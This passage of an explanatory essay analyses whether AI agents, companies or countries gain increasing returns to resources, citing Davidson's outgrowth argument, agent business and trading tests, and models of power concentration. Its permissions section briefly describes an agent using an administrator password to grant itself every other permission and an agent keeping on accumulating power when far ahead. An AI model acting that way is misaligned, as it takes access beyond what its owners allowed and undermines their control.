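where Y₀ is its output at the start and c is a constant. Differentiating gives dY/dt = cY², so γ is 2 and a country with twice the output grows at twice the percentage rate. Davidson chose the equation as an illustration and did not estimate it from data.

Trade weakens the leader's advantage, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the other 75% formed a single trading bloc, the bloc would grow three times as fast under the equation. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. He thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%.

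No country makes everything it needs, so one that cut off trade would have to rebuild whole industries, such as chipmaking equipment. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept the lost output, because an economy that doubled every few months or weeks would soon recover from even a large drop.

Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that others can copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and German factories, for example, would use them to build robots on German soil. In the equation, a follower's growth would then depend partly on the leader's discoveries, so the follower could grow faster than expected for its size. He tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop the copying. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*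 disagrees, arguing that secrets would leak much less once only AI systems held them. The commenter thinks that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

Davidson also considers a single company that acquires $1 trillion of the world's roughly $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If the company doubled its capital every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion. This calculation uses γ = 1, since each doubling takes equally long. The company overtakes everyone else because its growth rate is higher than theirs at any size. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after human-level AI, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He considered the scenario unlikely but plausible, and later raised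 his estimate of its likelihood because a company might first use AI research to reach much stronger AI.

### Customers

The number of customers limits growth in any one market. In July 2026, three models ran competing vending machines at the same location in a version of Andon Labs' simulation. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. When each runs alone, GPT-5.6 Sol averages $9,619 and Claude Opus 5 averages $11,182. A single round is weak evidence, but both models finished with less when they had to share customers.

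Up to that limit, word of mouth could give γ = 1 if every customer recruits others at the same rate. An agent that relies on advertising pays for each new customer, and pays more per customer once it has reached the people who are easiest to persuade.

The cost of training a model favours larger companies. Suppose a company spends $100 million on training and each customer pays $10 more than it costs to serve them. With 20 million customers the company makes a profit of $100 million, and with 40 million it makes $300 million. Doubling the customers triples the profit, so γ ≈ 1.6. Going from 200 million customers to 400 million raises the profit from $1.9 billion to $3.9 billion, so γ is only about 1.04. If the company spends its profits on gaining new customers at a constant price per customer, customer growth has the same exponents.

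Larger companies may choose to train more expensive models, in which case the training cost is no longer fixed. They would lose some of their profit advantage but might attract more customers with the better model.

Data and reputation could also raise γ. A company with more users sees more of its model's mistakes and can attract further users by correcting them. But the second million conversations probably contain fewer new mistakes than the first million, so the benefit of more data should shrink as the company grows. The benefit of reputation probably shrinks too, since a buyer who trusts a seller with 10,000 good reviews has little reason to place more trust in one with 20,000.

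### Permissions and power

Permissions are harder to fit into a formula because they have no natural unit. A second password for the same account adds nothing, while an administrator's password may let an agent give itself every other permission. Owners also tend to trust an agent with more access after it has used its existing access well. This could produce rising returns, but only while owners keep agreeing to grant more access.

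Some permissions are less useful without others. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) disputes the common claim that a cryptocurrency wallet makes an AI agent autonomous. The wallet lets the agent pay for things without asking a person each time, but an administrator can still shut down the server the agent runs on.

*The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) studies a related question about political power. It models families or groups that invest in power, such as connections, campaign money or weapons. More power gives them a better chance of winning conflicts over resources. Building power quickly costs more per unit, and power decays unless its owner maintains it.

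The chance of winning depends on the difference in power, so a lead of 110 to 100 is as good as a lead of 20 to 10. If the chance were proportional to k^γ, where k is the amount of power, the lead of 20 to 10 would be much better. The usual formula instead makes the chance proportional to e^(ck), where c is a constant. It has no fixed γ, because its slope on logarithmic axes is ck, which rises with power.

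In Papazyan's model, closely matched rivals keep investing to avoid falling behind, which helps keep them equal. Those who are far ahead or far behind invest less, because a little more power would hardly change their chances. An earlier model by Acemoğlu and Robinson showed that competition between two sides can lead to equality. Papazyan proves that equality always becomes unstable once a society has enough members, and that power then ends up with a few of them. This happens even if the powerful have no cost advantage in gaining more.

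The model is about people, but it gives a reason to be cautious about experiments with two or three AI agents, since a balance between a few agents might not hold among thousands. AI agents might also behave differently from Papazyan's players. An agent instructed to maximise its power may keep investing when it is already far ahead.

### Tests with the agents' own funds

Several groups have given AI agents money and measured how much they had left. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the lab Nof1, six models traded cryptocurrencies from 18 October to 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes how one agent managed an existing iPhone app for 24 hours, before the company tested seven models. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started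 five real businesses on 30 November 2026. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports the details.

| Test | Starting money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, 2025 | $10,000 for each of six models | $4,126 to $12,231 |
| One app business, 2026 | $350 | $250.50, no new revenue |
| Seven businesses, September 2026 | $300 each | No revenue |
| Fifteen businesses, November–December 2026 | $1,000 each | Losses of $18 to $503 |

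None of these tests estimates γ. Within each test, every agent started with the same amount, so the results can't show whether more money would have brought a higher percentage return. The agents in Alpha Arena ended with very different balances, but they ran on different models and chose different trades. Comparing tests doesn't help either, because the tasks differ.

Most of the businesses also don't show how an agent reinvests its gains, because they made none. The 15 businesses made 12 sales worth $826 in total, and lost $2,742 before the cost of compute. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost $203 per business on average, mainly because it spent money on advertising. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and lost only $89. The agent in charge of a shop in San Francisco had more money, $100,000 according to *World's first AI store manager*, but Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run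 Store* (2026) reported in September that the shop was losing money fast.

A direct test would give copies of the same model different sums, such as $1,000 and $10,000. If the small copies earned 5% and the large ones 8%, γ would be 1.2. But the returns in Alpha Arena had a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points, and if copies of one model varied as much, telling 5% from 8% would take more than 1,000 runs at each size.

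The nearest thing to this test is a simulated town in Nepal where 100 language-model agents worked, shopped and ran businesses. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents and compared them with the other 80. After 13 simulated days, 96.7% of the grant was left. The gap between the groups would have grown if money had earned more money, but the agents neither spent the grant nor used it profitably, so γ seems to have been close to 0 for cash in this town. Regmi and colleagues did not fit an exponent, though, and in another part of the study, replacing the language model changed every outcome they measured.

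Owning a business paid better than holding cash. When Regmi and colleagues raised the number of tourists twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, while wages hardly changed. Yet wealth became slightly less concentrated in a single 26-week run with a constant flow of tourists, as the Gini coefficient fell from 0.674 to 0.643. The correlation between agents' initial and final wealth ranks was 0.96 in two-week runs but 0.75 in the 26-week run, so a short experiment can make an early lead look more permanent than it is.

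Blockchain records cover more money, but much of it belongs to people. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined cryptocurrency projects that advertise AI investment agents, using data from October 2024 to November 2025. The 11 agent treasuries they analysed had paper gains of over $30 million, while buyers of the agents' tokens lost $191.7 million overall. The top 1% of wallets captured 81.4% of all gains, but these wallets belonged to the token buyers rather than the agents. In a separate sample of ten projects, only three traded actively with pooled funds, and Yu and colleagues could not verify that an AI made the trades without human help.

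Ownership of AI agents in public registers is also very unequal. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers 10,000 agents that appeared within eight hours on 29 January 2026. They belonged to 394 wallets, and the top ten held 51.4% of the agents. Owners can register many agents at once, and one registered 182 this way, so no agent needed to earn or reinvest anything to produce this concentration. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of agents on Ethereum, but only 12.1% on another blockchain where hardly anyone registered agents in batches.

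### Losing resources

In the standard network models, a node never loses a link. Money and compute disappear when an agent uses them, and equipment wears out. To include this, let each of the two agents from the first example lose 1.025k per unit of time:

dk/dt = k^γ − 1.025k

With γ = 1.5, an agent grows if it has more than 1.05 units and shrinks if it has less, so the agent with 1.1 units keeps growing and the one with 1.0 eventually loses everything. With γ = 0.5, both shrink towards the same level, about 0.95 units. With γ = 1, both lose 2.5% per unit of time, and the ratio between their holdings stays at 1.1. Losses therefore make a small early difference more important if γ is above 1, and an agent that would otherwise only have fallen behind can lose everything.

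Other people and agents can also take an agent's resources. In December 2025, an AI agent with $1,000 ran a vending kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's offices. Futurism reports that it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. According to Slashdot, the journalists had persuaded it to give away its entire stock. A larger agent is a more attractive target for such manipulation, which could lower its returns as it grows.

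Unlike nodes in the standard models, agents can also combine their resources. If γ is 1.5, an agent with 1.1 units grows faster than one with 1.0, but two agents with 1.0 each could merge and grow faster than the leader. Rising returns therefore give smaller competitors a strong reason to cooperate. Davidson points out that the coalition may not last. Out of 100 people with equal resources, 51 could join forces and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25.

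γ may also change as an agent grows, because fixed costs matter less and customers eventually run out. Suppose that the two agents grow with γ = 1.5 until each reaches the same upper limit. The leader gets there first, but the other is still only about 0.1 units of time behind, so it soon catches up and the ratio returns to 1.

Davidson expects something similar between countries once the leader reaches the limits of technology, unless it has used its lead to seize resources that nobody owns yet. One such resource is the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the remaining energy, its share would stay at 90%, but the others could no longer catch up by copying its technology.
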